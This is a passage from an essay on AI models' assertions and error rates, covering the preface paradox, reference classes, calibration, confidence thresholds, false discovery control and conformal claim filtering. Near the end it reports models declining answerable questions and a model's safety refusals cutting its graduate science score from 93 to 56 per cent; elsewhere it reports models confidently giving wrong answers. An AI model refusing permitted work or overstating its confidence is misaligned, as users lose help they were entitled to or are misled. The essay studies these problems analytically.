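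Like people, the models accepted the harmless sentences most often, Moore's sentences less often and the contradictions least often, except for Haiku with reasoning. Rewording Moore's sentences did not generally make the models accept them more often, so the models were probably not just recognising a familiar string of words. Acceptance of Moore's sentences did rise, by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without, when Robin was reading the claim aloud from a worksheet and adding a comment. Acceptance of the harmless sentences rose by only 6 and 15 points.

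Zheng and colleagues then asked each model what Robin would say in 12 situations, and separately which situations could have led Robin to say a given sentence. In most models' answers to the first question, Robin followed a belief norm. If Robin had evidence that the gate was closed but believed it was open, they answered that Robin would say it was not closed. Yet in answer to the second question, many of the same models chose that situation as one that could have led Robin to say "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". Reasoning made such mismatches more common. The Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 per cent of their written reasoning, and the researchers conclude that the models apply a remembered rule about the paradox instead of working out what a speaker is committed to.

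The study used only one form of Moore's sentence, in English, and did not include "p, but I do not know p". It did not test the preface statement or any other remark about a set of claims, and it did not examine the models' own assertions, since every sentence was Robin's. So it leaves open whether a model would object to giving a thousand answers and adding that some are false. A good test would have to disguise the preface paradox, because it is well known.

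### If assertion requires very little

Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, argue that assertion requires much less than knowledge. Suppose Claire has bought 500 of the 2,000 tickets in an office lottery and 1,500 colleagues have one each. Someone asked who will win can naturally reply, "It'll be Claire", although her chance of winning is only a quarter. Mandelkern and Dorst think that speakers should say the strongest thing they believe about the question, and that a belief can be little more than a best guess. A good guess balances the chance of being right against how informative it is.

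Critics classify such replies as predictions or guesses, which may have looser rules than assertions. Mandelkern and Dorst do not mind if people call the replies "sayings" rather than assertions. But they argue that nobody has found a way to separate real assertions from other sayings without assuming that assertions need strong support.

They also have to explain why "Claire will win, but I'm not sure she will" sounds wrong if the speaker doesn't need to be sure. They tentatively answer that a speaker must act as if certain while making an assertion, but not before or afterwards. A game-show contestant can say that a war started in 1760 and then add, in a new sentence, that this is only a guess. On this account, an author can act as if certain of each sentence in turn without acting as if certain of the whole book, and can admit in the preface that the book contains errors.

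One of their examples varies the preface paradox. A host has 98 acceptances for a gala, and each guest independently has a 1 per cent chance of not turning up. When someone asks how many guests will come, the host can say "Ninety-eight", although the probability that they all come is 37 per cent. The host thus asserts something equivalent to the conjunction, whereas Makinson's author avoids asserting the conjunction.

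This works only because the party is fairly small. The most likely number of guests is 98, just ahead of 97. With more than 99 acceptances, full attendance would no longer be the most likely outcome, and with 1,000 the best guess would be 990. Similarly, if a system has given a million answers with a credence of 0.999 in each, the best guess is that about 999,000 are true, which implies the preface statement.

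If Mandelkern and Dorst are right, all n+1 assertions can comply with the norm, because each sentence is the best answer to its own question and the preface statement is the best answer to whether the book contains errors. It is still unclear how much a listener can infer from an answer, since "The museum opened in 1987" might express near certainty or a guess with a one-in-four chance of being right. Mandelkern and Dorst accept that standards vary with the context, and that a witness under oath should not just say whatever they think. A developer would still have to decide which standard the system's answers should meet.

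### Do chatbots assert anything?

Philosophers disagree about whether chatbots make assertions. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, lists many who think they do, including two who argue that an airport announcement informs passengers in the same way whether a person or a computer makes it. Almotahari replies that human assertion passes on knowledge through cooperation between speakers who respect each other, and that present language models cannot cooperate in this way. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that to make assertions a speaker must be open to sanctions from those it deals with, and that even models trained to give correct answers may not be. They add that people can use AI systems to make assertions on their own behalf, which would put the company that runs a system in the position of Makinson's author. The puzzle arises whoever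 is right, because a developer still has to choose between requiring the system's outputs to be true and requiring them to have strong enough support. The n answers and the statement that some of them are false can all meet the second requirement, but they cannot all meet the first.

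## Does a known error rate count against each individual answer?

Suppose testing shows that 1 per cent of a system's answers are false, but nobody can tell which. A critic could argue that this weakens the support for every answer.

1. One per cent of the system's answers are false.
2. Nothing marks the false answers out from the true ones.
3. So there is a reason to doubt any given answer.
4. A reason to doubt an answer defeats its justification.
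5. So no answer is justified.

Ryan's principle about competing statements leads to the same conclusion, and so does Smith's theory if all the answers are equally well supported. But step 4 is too strong, because a defeater can weaken a justification without removing it. If the error rate is all anyone knows about an answer, the rational credence in it is 0.99, so someone whose threshold for belief is 0.95 can still believe it.

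As the system gives more answers at the same error rate, the preface statement becomes more probable, but the chance that any given answer is false stays at one in a hundred. Learning the error rate can even give users reason to trust each answer more, for example when the system is right 99 per cent of the time and they had assumed 95.

Dutant and Littlejohn, in *Defeaters as Indicators of Ignorance*, imagine someone who memorises a phone book and then learns from an errata slip that it contains an error, but not where. They think the slip might reduce the person's confidence in some entries, but clearly not by enough to make every entry unbelievable. Like Praolini, they add that learning there is exactly one error can be a reason for more confidence.

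If answers are independent and each has a credence of 0.99, learning that at least one is false raises the probability that a given answer is false from 0.01 to 0.01 divided by the probability of at least one error. This follows because if the given answer is false, then at least one answer is false.

| Answers in the set | Credence in each after learning that at least one is false | Credence in each after learning that exactly one is false |
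|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.3% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 89.5% | 90% |
| 100 | 98.4% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 99.0% | 99.9% |

News of an unidentified error is therefore serious for a leaflet with three claims and almost irrelevant for a thousand answers.

### Two kinds of question

The argument's second step, that nothing distinguishes the false answers from the true ones, is often untrue. Suppose nine in ten questions are routine and the rest are hard, and the system answers the routine ones with 99.9 per cent accuracy and the hard ones with 91 per cent. In a million answers, we should expect 900 errors among the 900,000 routine ones and 9,000 among the 100,000 hard ones. That makes 9,900 errors, or an overall error rate of 0.99 per cent.

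The overall error rate is correct, but it doesn't match the rate for either routine or hard questions. A user who applies it to individual answers overestimates the risk of error about tenfold for a routine answer and underestimates it about ninefold for a hard one. If belief requires a credence of at least 0.95, the overall rate seems to justify believing every answer, even though the hard ones should have a credence of only 0.91.

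Real systems show similar differences. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked AI models 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. When given only the documents needed for the answer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol was right 82.9 per cent of the time. It was right every time on questions that required two linked look-ups, but only 66.7 per cent of the time on those that required five. Only seven questions required five look-ups, and Sánchez warns that some of the conclusions depend on how the software graded the answers. Even so, the gap is wide enough to make the average a poor guide to accuracy on either kind of question.

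Models sometimes make more errors on the kinds of question we would expect to be easier. In a separate test of reading charts from images, five of the six models answered every one-step question correctly and did slightly worse on two-step questions. The sixth, Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro, answered 67.6 per cent of one-step questions correctly and 92.6 per cent of two-step questions. A user would have been wrong to trust its answers more when the question looked simpler.

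### Choosing the reference class

Dividing questions into kinds raises an old problem in probability theory. A frequency describes a group of cases, called a reference class, and the same case usually belongs to many such classes. Suppose a user asks when a small-town museum opened. The system is right 99.5 per cent of the time on questions about dates and 90 per cent of the time on questions about small museums. The question belongs to both classes, and neither contains the other, so the error rates alone do not determine whether the credence in the answer should be 0.995, 0.9 or something else.

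Narrowing the class to questions about the dates of small museums may leave only three tested cases, which is too few to estimate an error rate. Each further detail, such as the country or the language of the sources, leaves fewer. The narrowest class contains only the user's own question, and its error rate is either 0 or 100 per cent, depending on whether the answer is correct, which is what the user wants to find out.

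Philosophers have usually treated the reference class problem as a problem for frequentists, who define probabilities as frequencies. Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* argues that the other main interpretations of probability face versions of it, including the view that probabilities are a person's degrees of belief. So calling the figure a credence doesn't remove the need to choose a reference class.

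A developer can do more about it than a user with one question. If the two classes suggest error rates of 0.5 and 10 per cent, the developer can test 200 questions that belong to both. The developer should expect about one error if the first rate is right and about 20 if the second is, so the test will show if either is badly wrong, and it may point to a third figure. Multicalibration methods are designed to make a system's probabilities match the actual frequencies in many overlapping groups at once, but they need enough data about each group, so some uncertainty about the single question will remain.

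The overall error rate is thus a starting point for judging an answer when someone knows nothing more specific about it. It should carry less weight once they know what kind of question was asked, where the answer came from, or how the system reached it.

### Doubting one's own reasoning

If a system took an opening date from the museum's own website, the useful error rate is the one for dates obtained that way. But the system could have misread the page, so it still has to consider its own fallibility even when it has specific evidence. In *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, Christensen (2007) examines the hardest case for this claim, a logical proof, whose conclusion cannot be false if the proof is correct. Christensen remembers making mistakes when balancing a chequebook, and concludes that it would be foolish to bet a house against a nickel that a proof of a fairly complex theorem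 is correct, even after checking it several times.

Christensen argues that having a correct proof does not entitle someone to dismiss doubts about their own reasoning. He considers the reply that the proof shows the theorem is true, and therefore also that no mistake has led anyone to believe a false theorem. He tests this reply with a story about a friend who has been slipping a drug into people's coffee. The drug makes 99 per cent of people prone to reasoning errors they do not notice, and the other 1 per cent are immune. If the reply worked, an immune coffee drinker with a correct proof could ignore the news about the drug. Christensen thinks this would be highly irrational, and that the reply works no better when the doubt is milder.

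Christensen also considers someone who is certain of 10,000 theorems in a row. If that certainty were rational, the person could infer that they had got all 10,000 right, although nobody had checked any of them. He compares this to a driver who reads the fuel level off the gauge, then concludes that the gauge is accurate because its reading matches that level. A developer who assumed that every answer was true and inferred an error rate of zero would be reasoning in the same way.

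Schechter's *Rational Self-Doubt and the Failure of Closure* explains how self-doubt can weaken a conclusion without weakening the evidence for it. In an example he credits to Adam Elga, a pilot correctly calculates which way to turn the plane, then realises that the altitude has probably caused hypoxia. Mild hypoxia makes people prone to errors they cannot detect. The figures still support the calculated direction as well as before, and the hypoxia is not evidence against it, but the pilot may have misjudged what the figures support. Philosophers call this higher-order defeat.

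A defender of the pilot could borrow Williamson's reply to the preface paradox, which is that an author may know every claim in the book, and even their conjunction, without knowing that they know it. Evidence of fallibility would then leave the pilot's belief about the direction intact and only prevent the pilot from being justified in thinking that the belief is justified. Schechter objects that turning the plane without rechecking the calculation would be irresponsible. Williamson's reply can perhaps excuse the pilot for checking, but it doesn't explain why failing to check would be wrong.

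Schechter thinks the defeat is only partial, so his view doesn't support the critic who rejects every answer. His main example is a very long chain of deductions, like Lasonen-Aarnio's. The small risks of error add up, so a reasoner should not believe the final conclusion, but these risks give no reason to reject any particular step.

One objection to Schechter's argument is that it requires endless checking, because if every method of reasoning needs an allowance for error, so does the method of making allowances. He answers that people should check their reasoning as much as is reasonable given their resources, and that those with greater resources have greater responsibilities. A model should also not allow for the same errors twice. If its 99 per cent confidence already takes its past errors into account, its 1 per cent error rate is no reason to lower that confidence to 98.

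Weighing a general record against specific evidence can be difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives the example of an eyewitness who saw someone close up and later learns that eyewitnesses are generally overconfident, especially under stress. It seems the witness should have some doubts but shouldn't disregard what they saw. According to the entry, there is no obvious general rule for settling such conflicts. It would help to test how often witnesses at that distance and under that much stress identify the right person, which again involves choosing a reference class.

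Dutant and Littlejohn instead treat a defeater as evidence that a person is not in a position to know something. On their view, it is rational to believe a claim if it is probable enough that the belief would be knowledge. The news about hypoxia is a defeater because it lowers the probability that the pilot knows which way to turn, even if the calculation entails the result. In a long book with one unidentified error, however, the author probably knows any given claim, so it is rational for the author to believe each one. Someone who has only the odds cannot rationally believe that a lottery ticket has lost, because odds alone cannot provide knowledge.

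This account separates probability from rational belief. In one example, Agnes has files on two suspects, one containing only statistical evidence and the other an eyewitness report. She then discovers that she has mixed up the files. The suspect whose file contains the eyewitness report is now less likely to be guilty than she had thought, yet for the first time it is rational for Agnes to believe that this suspect is guilty. Like Smith's theory, the account would favour an answer that a system took from a reliable page over a guess of a kind that is right 99 per cent of the time.

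### Can a model tell which of its answers are doubtful?

If a model had a reliable sign of which answers were doubtful, the overall error rate would matter much less. Researchers have tested the confidence that models state, the agreement among repeated answers and patterns in the models' internal activity. They often evaluate these signals by AUROC, the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. In OpenAI's 2024 SimpleQA tests, both stated confidence and agreement were informative about whether an answer was right.

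In recent tests, a model's stated confidence has ranged from an excellent to a nearly useless guide to which of its answers are correct. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked models from two families the same 100 trivia questions and obtained AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. These figures rest on only nine errors by one model and eight by the other. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on the user's own device. Its stated confidence averaged about 99 per cent, but its AUROC was 0.529 on trivia and 0.519 on mathematical word problems, barely better than chance.

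Calibration also differed between models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which measures it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than models from the previous generation. Larger models were consistently better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation. The wording of the request also affects stated confidence. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request without changing its meaning or the answers being assessed, confidence crossed a cut-off of 0.8 for between 4 and 9 per cent of the answers.

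Asking a question several times and checking whether the answers agree takes more computation, and the results are also mixed. For the model on the user's device, agreement among five samples was the only signal that worked well on both tasks. In the study of 100 trivia questions, agreement with three extra samples had AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790 for the two models, clearly worse than stated confidence. All three extra samples repeated the error for four of the first model's nine wrong answers and two of the second model's eight.

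Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, studied this problem on a larger scale, using 265,000 samples collected by 53 participants in a graduate computing course, who drew 50 answers to each question from a model. On difficult multiple-choice science questions, at least 80 per cent of the answers from GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, agreed in 77 per cent of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48 per cent of those cases. A smaller model that reasoned step by step before answering was wrong in 28 per cent of its high-agreement cases. Ding also found signs that models from OpenAI and Anthropic choose the same wrong answers more often than chance predicts, so a second model's agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems.

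A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a model's internal activity. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded this activity in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, after each model had read a question but before it began its answer. Probes trained on trivia questions predicted whether the answer would be right, including on other sets of factual questions, and did so better than the models' stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a similar gap in models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Probes scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on questions where the models' stated confidence was close to useless. The models' internal activity thus contains some information about their errors that their stated confidence does not reflect.

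But a probe that works on one kind of question may fail on another. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Orgad and colleagues in which probes transferred between similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual recall, but not between very different ones. A developer who relies on a probe therefore has to know which tasks resemble the ones it was trained on.

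Even a useful signal leaves many errors in a large set. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that when Google's Gemma model checked its own answers, it confirmed 98 per cent of the right ones and 68 per cent of the wrong ones. Suppose a system with a 1 per cent error rate checked a million of its answers and confirmed them at the same rates. It would reject 3,200 of the 10,000 false answers, along with 19,800 true ones. The error rate among the confirmed answers would fall only to about 0.7 per cent. The check would give a reason to treat the two groups differently, even though 86 per cent of the rejected answers would be true.

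### When news about the whole set changes a single answer

Suppose a system states 99 per cent confidence in each of a million answers. The expected number of errors is then 10,000, so an audit that finds about that many gives no reason to change the credence in any answer. If the audit indicates about 50,000 errors, the stated confidence is too high, and without further information the credence in each answer should fall to 95 per cent.

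An audit can also change the credence in individual answers by showing where the errors are, even if it finds about as many as expected. In the example with two kinds of question, someone who knows only the overall error rate has a credence of about 0.99 in every answer. If the developer then finds that most of the errors are in the hard questions, that credence should fall to 0.91 for answers to hard questions and rise to 0.999 for answers to routine ones.

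A shared faulty source can have a much larger effect. Suppose a system took the opening dates of 1,000 museums from one directory, and a user reports that one date is wrong. If the directory's compiler mistyped that date, the other 999 are about as reliable as before, but if a spreadsheet error moved the whole column of dates down one row, nearly all are wrong. The directory then no longer supports any of the 1,000 answers, including the few that are right by coincidence, though answers based on other sources keep their support. A single error can therefore matter more than a published error rate, and it is worth finding out what caused it before deciding how many other answers to doubt.

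If a model's confidence turns out to be badly calibrated, that affects every answer for which someone relied on that confidence. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, and estimate that chance for each. The researchers excluded 13, mostly because the problem had already been solved or the statement was defective. For the other 87, the average estimate was 61.7 per cent, which implies about 54 solutions. The model solved nine, or 10.3 per cent.

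These were forecasts about future attempts rather than confidence in finished answers, but they show how such a discovery should change individual credences. The model solved three of the eight problems it had given an 80 to 89 per cent chance of solving, and two of the 42 it had given a 50 to 59 per cent chance. Anyone who took an estimate of 85 per cent at face value should now use something closer to 40, though eight problems are too few for a precise correction. The estimates were still useful for choosing between problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. A mathematician with time for only a few should start with the ones the model rated highest, but should not expect to solve most of them. The correction comes from one model's forecasts in one branch of mathematics and might not fit the same model's forecasts in number theory.

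## Should a system that answers more questions demand more confidence for each?

A system that gives a million answers is far more likely to make at least one mistake than a system that gives ten, so perhaps it should be surer of each answer before giving it. Statisticians have a similar problem. By the usual standard, a researcher who tests a useless drug has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it works, so testing 100 useless drugs should produce about five such mistakes. Statisticians' two main ways of dealing with this lead to very different advice for a system that answers questions.

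### Limiting the chance of any error

The familywise error rate is the probability of making at least one false discovery in a set, or family, of tests. The Bonferroni correction keeps this rate low by dividing the permitted risk equally among the tests. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) explain in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* that a researcher who runs m tests, each at level α/m, has a probability of at most α of making any false discovery.

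For answers, a familywise limit amounts to keeping the preface statement improbable. If a developer wants at most a 5 per cent chance of any false answer among a million, the chance of error for each answer can be no more than

0.05 / 1,000,000 = 0.00000005

or one in 20 million. This is the sum rule for improbabilities in reverse, so it holds whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, the permitted risk rises only slightly, to about one in 19.5 million.

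The error rates reported earlier are far above this limit, so a system asked ordinary questions could meet it only by declining to answer almost all of them.

The limit also depends on which answers the developer counts as one family. If the family is a day's answers, the system needs more confidence in each answer on a busy day than on a quiet one. A developer could relax the limit tenfold by splitting the service into ten, each with its own name and its own 5 per cent allowance. These choices have nothing to do with how well supported an answer is or how much harm it could do.

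Another drawback of a familywise limit is that it treats one error as just as bad as ten thousand. Benjamini and Hochberg object that the number of errors often matters, not only whether there are any. They think familywise control is important when a single error would probably make an overall conclusion wrong, as when doctors choose one treatment from several that have apparently beaten the standard one. The restaurant licence report was such a case, because its conclusion depended on all forty claims. A million unrelated answers to a million people do not support any overall conclusion.

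### Limiting the share of errors

Benjamini and Hochberg proposed limiting the false discovery rate instead, the expected share of discoveries that are false (counted as zero when there are no discoveries). Their procedure uses p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the treatment made no difference.

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
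2. Compare the smallest with q × 1/m, the second smallest with q × 2/m, and so on, where q is the chosen limit on the false discovery rate.
3. Find the largest p-value that does not exceed its limit. Count that result, and every result with a smaller p-value, as a discovery.

They applied it to a trial that compared two treatments for heart attacks in 421 patients. One group of 15 comparisons covered deaths, bleeding and other events, and its four smallest p-values were 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0019 and 0.0095. Only the first three are below the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.05/15, or 0.0033. With a 5 per cent limit on the false discovery rate, the fourth p-value has to be below 0.05 × 4/15, or 0.0133, so the result it belongs to, a reduction in deaths, also counts as a discovery.

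Suppose the researchers had made 150 comparisons and each of these 15 p-values had turned up ten times. The Bonferroni cut-off would fall to 0.00033, and only the ten results at 0.0001 would meet it, or one in 15 instead of three in 15. The false discovery procedure would accept 40 results, which is still four in 15, so it does not become stricter merely because the number of tests grows.

A developer can work directly with a system's credence in each answer, whereas a p-value is not the probability that a discovery is false. If a well-calibrated system answers only when its credence is at least 0.99, the expected share of false answers is at most 1 per cent, whether it gives a hundred answers or a billion.

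However, a limit on the share of errors lets accurate answers to easy questions offset errors on hard ones. In the earlier example of routine and hard questions, 9 per cent of the answers to hard questions were false, but the overall error rate was 0.99 per cent, within a 1 per cent limit. If people asked the system another million routine questions, it could answer 112,500 more hard ones at the same 9 per cent error rate without exceeding the limit. A person with a hard question would then get an unreliable answer only because other people had asked easy ones. Requiring a minimum credence for each answer prevents this, but the developer still has to choose the minimum.

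### The costs of error and silence

Suppose that, compared with no answer, a right answer benefits the person who asked by B and a wrong answer harms them by C. Giving an answer with credence p then has a positive expected benefit when p is greater than C/(B + C). This is Easwaran's threshold W/(R + W), with practical benefits and harms in place of the value of true and false beliefs. If benefits and harms add up across everyone who asks, the best policy is to give every answer whose own expected benefit is positive, no matter how many other answers the system gives.

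The table compares a question about a film's release year with one about whether two medicines are safe to take together. The system is 98 per cent confident in both answers.

| | Film | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of a right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Harm of a wrong answer | 1 | 199 |
| Confidence needed | 50% | 99.5% |
| Expected result for one person | +0.96 | −3 |
| Expected result for ten people | +9.6 | −30 |
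| Expected result for a million people | +960,000 | −3,000,000 |

The system should answer the question about the film and not the one about the medicines, whether ten people ask or a million. A larger audience increases the total benefit or harm a policy does, but doesn't change whether the policy is a good one.

The figures also depend on what happens if the system doesn't answer. The table assumes the person can ask a pharmacist. Someone who can't might guess, with an expected loss of, say, 20. A right answer is then 21 better than no answer and a wrong one 179 worse, so the confidence needed drops to 179/200, or 89.5 per cent, and the system should answer. The system may therefore need different levels of confidence to answer the same question for different people.

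Each person who asks about the medicines takes the same gamble, however many others ask. One objection is that at a large scale somebody is almost certain to be seriously harmed. A system that was 99.6 per cent confident would pass the threshold, and about 4,000 of a million answers would be wrong. A small convenience for everyone else may seem a poor reason to accept that. But if it is a bad gamble, then 199 was too low a figure for the harm, and correcting it raises the threshold for a single person as well.

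### Telling a model how confident to be

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes putting a threshold of this kind into the instructions for AI tests. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer would score 1, "I don't know" would score 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

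Since 1 − t is positive, answering raises the expected score only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 for a target of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. The penalty of 199 in the medicines example corresponds to a target of 0.995. The Bonferroni limit of one error in 20 million corresponds to a penalty of 19,999,999, so a developer who adopted it would treat a false answer as nearly 20 million times as bad as a true one is good.

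Some exams for people, including older versions of the American SAT, have also taken points off for wrong answers. Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm an error does, but the paper calls this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. Even an arbitrary confidence target makes grading fair if the instructions state it. One model could then score best at every target, whereas with an unstated penalty, a model that answers less often scores best with some graders and one that answers more often scores best with others.

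Models do not automatically follow such instructions. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that they would lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer, which should have raised the confidence they required before answering from 9 to 99 per cent. The models hardly abstained more as the penalty rose. The researchers then had software apply the formula to each model's stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. With penalties of 10 or more, this raised the average score of each of the ten models. GPT-5-mini's rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. So the models' stated confidence contained information that they did not use when deciding whether to answer. But all ten scores were still below zero, which means that every model would have done better by never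 answering.

A newer model had a similar problem with legal questions. *Commit or Abstain? (2026)* gave GPT-6 Luna lists of possible court holdings, some of which omitted the correct one. When the correct holding was missing, the model picked a wrong one 60 per cent of the time, with an average stated confidence of 0.91. Abstaining whenever its stated confidence was below 0.90 greatly reduced the wrong picks, but finding that cut-off required questions with known answers.

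Training can make a model respond to the confidence target. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, explain why an earlier attempt failed. A common training algorithm has a model try each question several times and rescales the rewards within each group of attempts. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, for example, the rescaling cancels out the size of the penalty, so a target of 0.9 trains the model in the same way as a target of 0.5. Without this rescaling, and with smaller rewards at high targets to keep training stable, a small model, Qwen3-4B, learned to respond differently to different targets. When the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, its average abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19 to 49 per cent, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68 to 81 per cent.

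That is still short of 90. The model did best on school mathematics, where it met every target. On the corrected version of SimpleQA, the accuracy of its answers fell short of the target by an average of 38 percentage points. The researchers suggest that errors on such questions more often come from missing knowledge, which makes it harder for a model to tell which questions it can answer.

### Removing claims until a target is met

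When a long response contains doubtful claims, a system can delete them and keep the rest instead of declining to answer. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, do this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to set a cut-off for new ones. A developer could set the cut-off so that 90 per cent of responses contain no false claims.

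1. Collect a model's responses to 99 questions, split them into single claims and have people check each claim.
2. Score each claim, for example by counting how often it recurs when the model answers the same question five more times.
3. For each question, find the lowest cut-off that would remove every false claim from the response.
4. Sort the 99 cut-offs from lowest to highest and choose the 90th.
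5. Delete every claim that scores below this cut-off from all future responses.

If a new question comes from the same source as the other 99, the cut-off it needs is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th. There is therefore at least a 90 per cent chance that the chosen cut-off is high enough for it. This reasoning works for any model and any way of scoring claims, but a poor scoring method will delete many true claims along with the false ones.

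When Mohri and Hashimoto applied the method to biographies written by GPT-4, the share with no false claims rose from about 25 to about 80 per cent, and the biographies kept around half their claims. The filtered biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, for example, still described his career at *The Globe and Mail* but no longer gave his date of birth.

The method combines the two aims from statistics. It limits the chance that a response contains any false claim, so longer responses tend to need a stricter cut-off. Across responses, it limits only the share that contain a false claim, so the cut-off does not depend on how many people use the system.

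The guarantee holds only on average. A system that writes equally many biographies of famous and obscure people might meet an 80 per cent target by producing error-free biographies for 95 per cent of the famous people and 65 per cent of the obscure ones. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift? (2026)* found this problem in models that classify images, where a fairly high average could hide severe failures on difficult classes.

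The guarantee can also fail if new questions or responses differ from those used to set the cut-off. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set cut-offs using claims written by GPT-4 and applied them to claims from other models. Factuality sometimes fell below the target, especially in mathematics. It also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough similar falsehoods to the calibration data restored factuality to the target, but left many more responses empty. An empty response counts as factual because it contains no false claims, so a system can meet a demanding target by returning empty responses.

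Deleting claims is riskier in an argument than in a biography, because later steps may rely on the deleted claims. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality (2025)* therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual.

### What models lose by abstaining

Abstaining does little harm if a model declines mainly the questions it would have got wrong. In *KGHaluBench (2026)*, a test of knowledge about people, places and other subjects, the small models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described the right subject in 38.8 per cent of their responses. But Llama was wrong only 30 per cent of the time, compared with 58.7 per cent for Gemma, because it abstained much more often. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 seemed too cautious, each declining about half the questions. The paper recommends that a model which declines should say where to find reliable information,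 which would make abstaining less of a loss for the user.

Instructions to abstain can make a model decline questions it could have answered. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification (2026)* found that they stopped two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, from answering without adequate evidence, but the models also declined 10 per cent of the questions with adequate evidence. Training may be more selective. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models (2026)* reports that a moderate reward for saying "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

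Better models can give more right answers and fewer wrong ones. On AA-Omniscience, the knowledge test on which GPT-5.5 scored 57 per cent in April 2026, Artificial Analysis now reports 79 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 also scores 67 on the test's index, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. This implies that it answered about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly and left most of the other 9 per cent unanswered. A year earlier, the best models scored barely above zero on the index, according to Artificial Analysis (2025).

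The index deducts one point for a wrong answer, which is equivalent to a confidence target of 0.5. This is reasonable for questions like the film one. With the penalty of 199 from the medicines example, the same responses would score 79 − 12 × 199, or about −2,300 per hundred questions, which is far worse than not answering at all. A model that does well on the index might still answer too readily for medical use.

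When a system declines to answer, the harm can also fall mainly on a few users. Claude Fable 5 declines some questions for safety reasons rather than because it is unsure, and passes them to another model if the developer allows it. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that counting these refusals as failures lowered the model's overall score on one set of tests only from 75.1 to 74.9 per cent, but its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 93 to 56 per cent. A developer who looked only at the overall score would conclude that the refusals barely matter, but a chemist might find the model useless.

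### When harms do not simply add up

The argument that the number of answers makes no difference assumes that two false answers do twice as much harm as one. This assumption can fail when a system repeats an answer. Suppose a million people ask when voter registration closes. A right answer gives each person 1 unit of benefit, a wrong one does 9 units of harm, and the system's credence in its answer is 0.99. The expected number of wrong answers is 10,000 whether the system works out the date separately for each person or repeats one stored answer, but with a stored answer either everybody gets the wrong date or nobody does.

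A million people missing the deadline could change the result of an election, while 10,000 people scattered across the country are less likely to. If changing the result adds a harm of 200 million, the stored answer is worth giving only if confidence in it is above 209/210, or about 99.5 per cent, instead of 90 per cent. The threshold rises because so many people receive the same answer, so a million questions about a million different museums would not raise it.

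Chatbots do not always give the same answer to the same question. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best model scored 92.4 per cent on Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam*, which measures how often models get easy questions right every time. Some errors on easy questions therefore reach only some of the people who ask, though an error from a faulty source is more likely to reach all of them.

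Harms can also grow faster than the number of errors when many people rely on one system. Suppose 100 pharmacies in a region seek advice on how much flu vaccine to order, and each answer has a 2 per cent chance of being far too low. If they all use separate sources whose errors are independent, two pharmacies will run out on average, and their neighbours can supply the customers. If the region can cope with up to ten pharmacies running out, the chance of a regional shortage is less than one in 100,000. If all 100 pharmacies follow the same advice from one AI system, the average is still two, but there is a 2 per cent chance that they all run out.

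The system would have to be more than 99.999 per cent sure of its advice to bring the risk of a shortage back below one in 100,000. Consulting several systems instead would probably be easier for the pharmacies, but it may help less than they expect, since Ding found signs that models from different companies tend to choose the same wrong answers.

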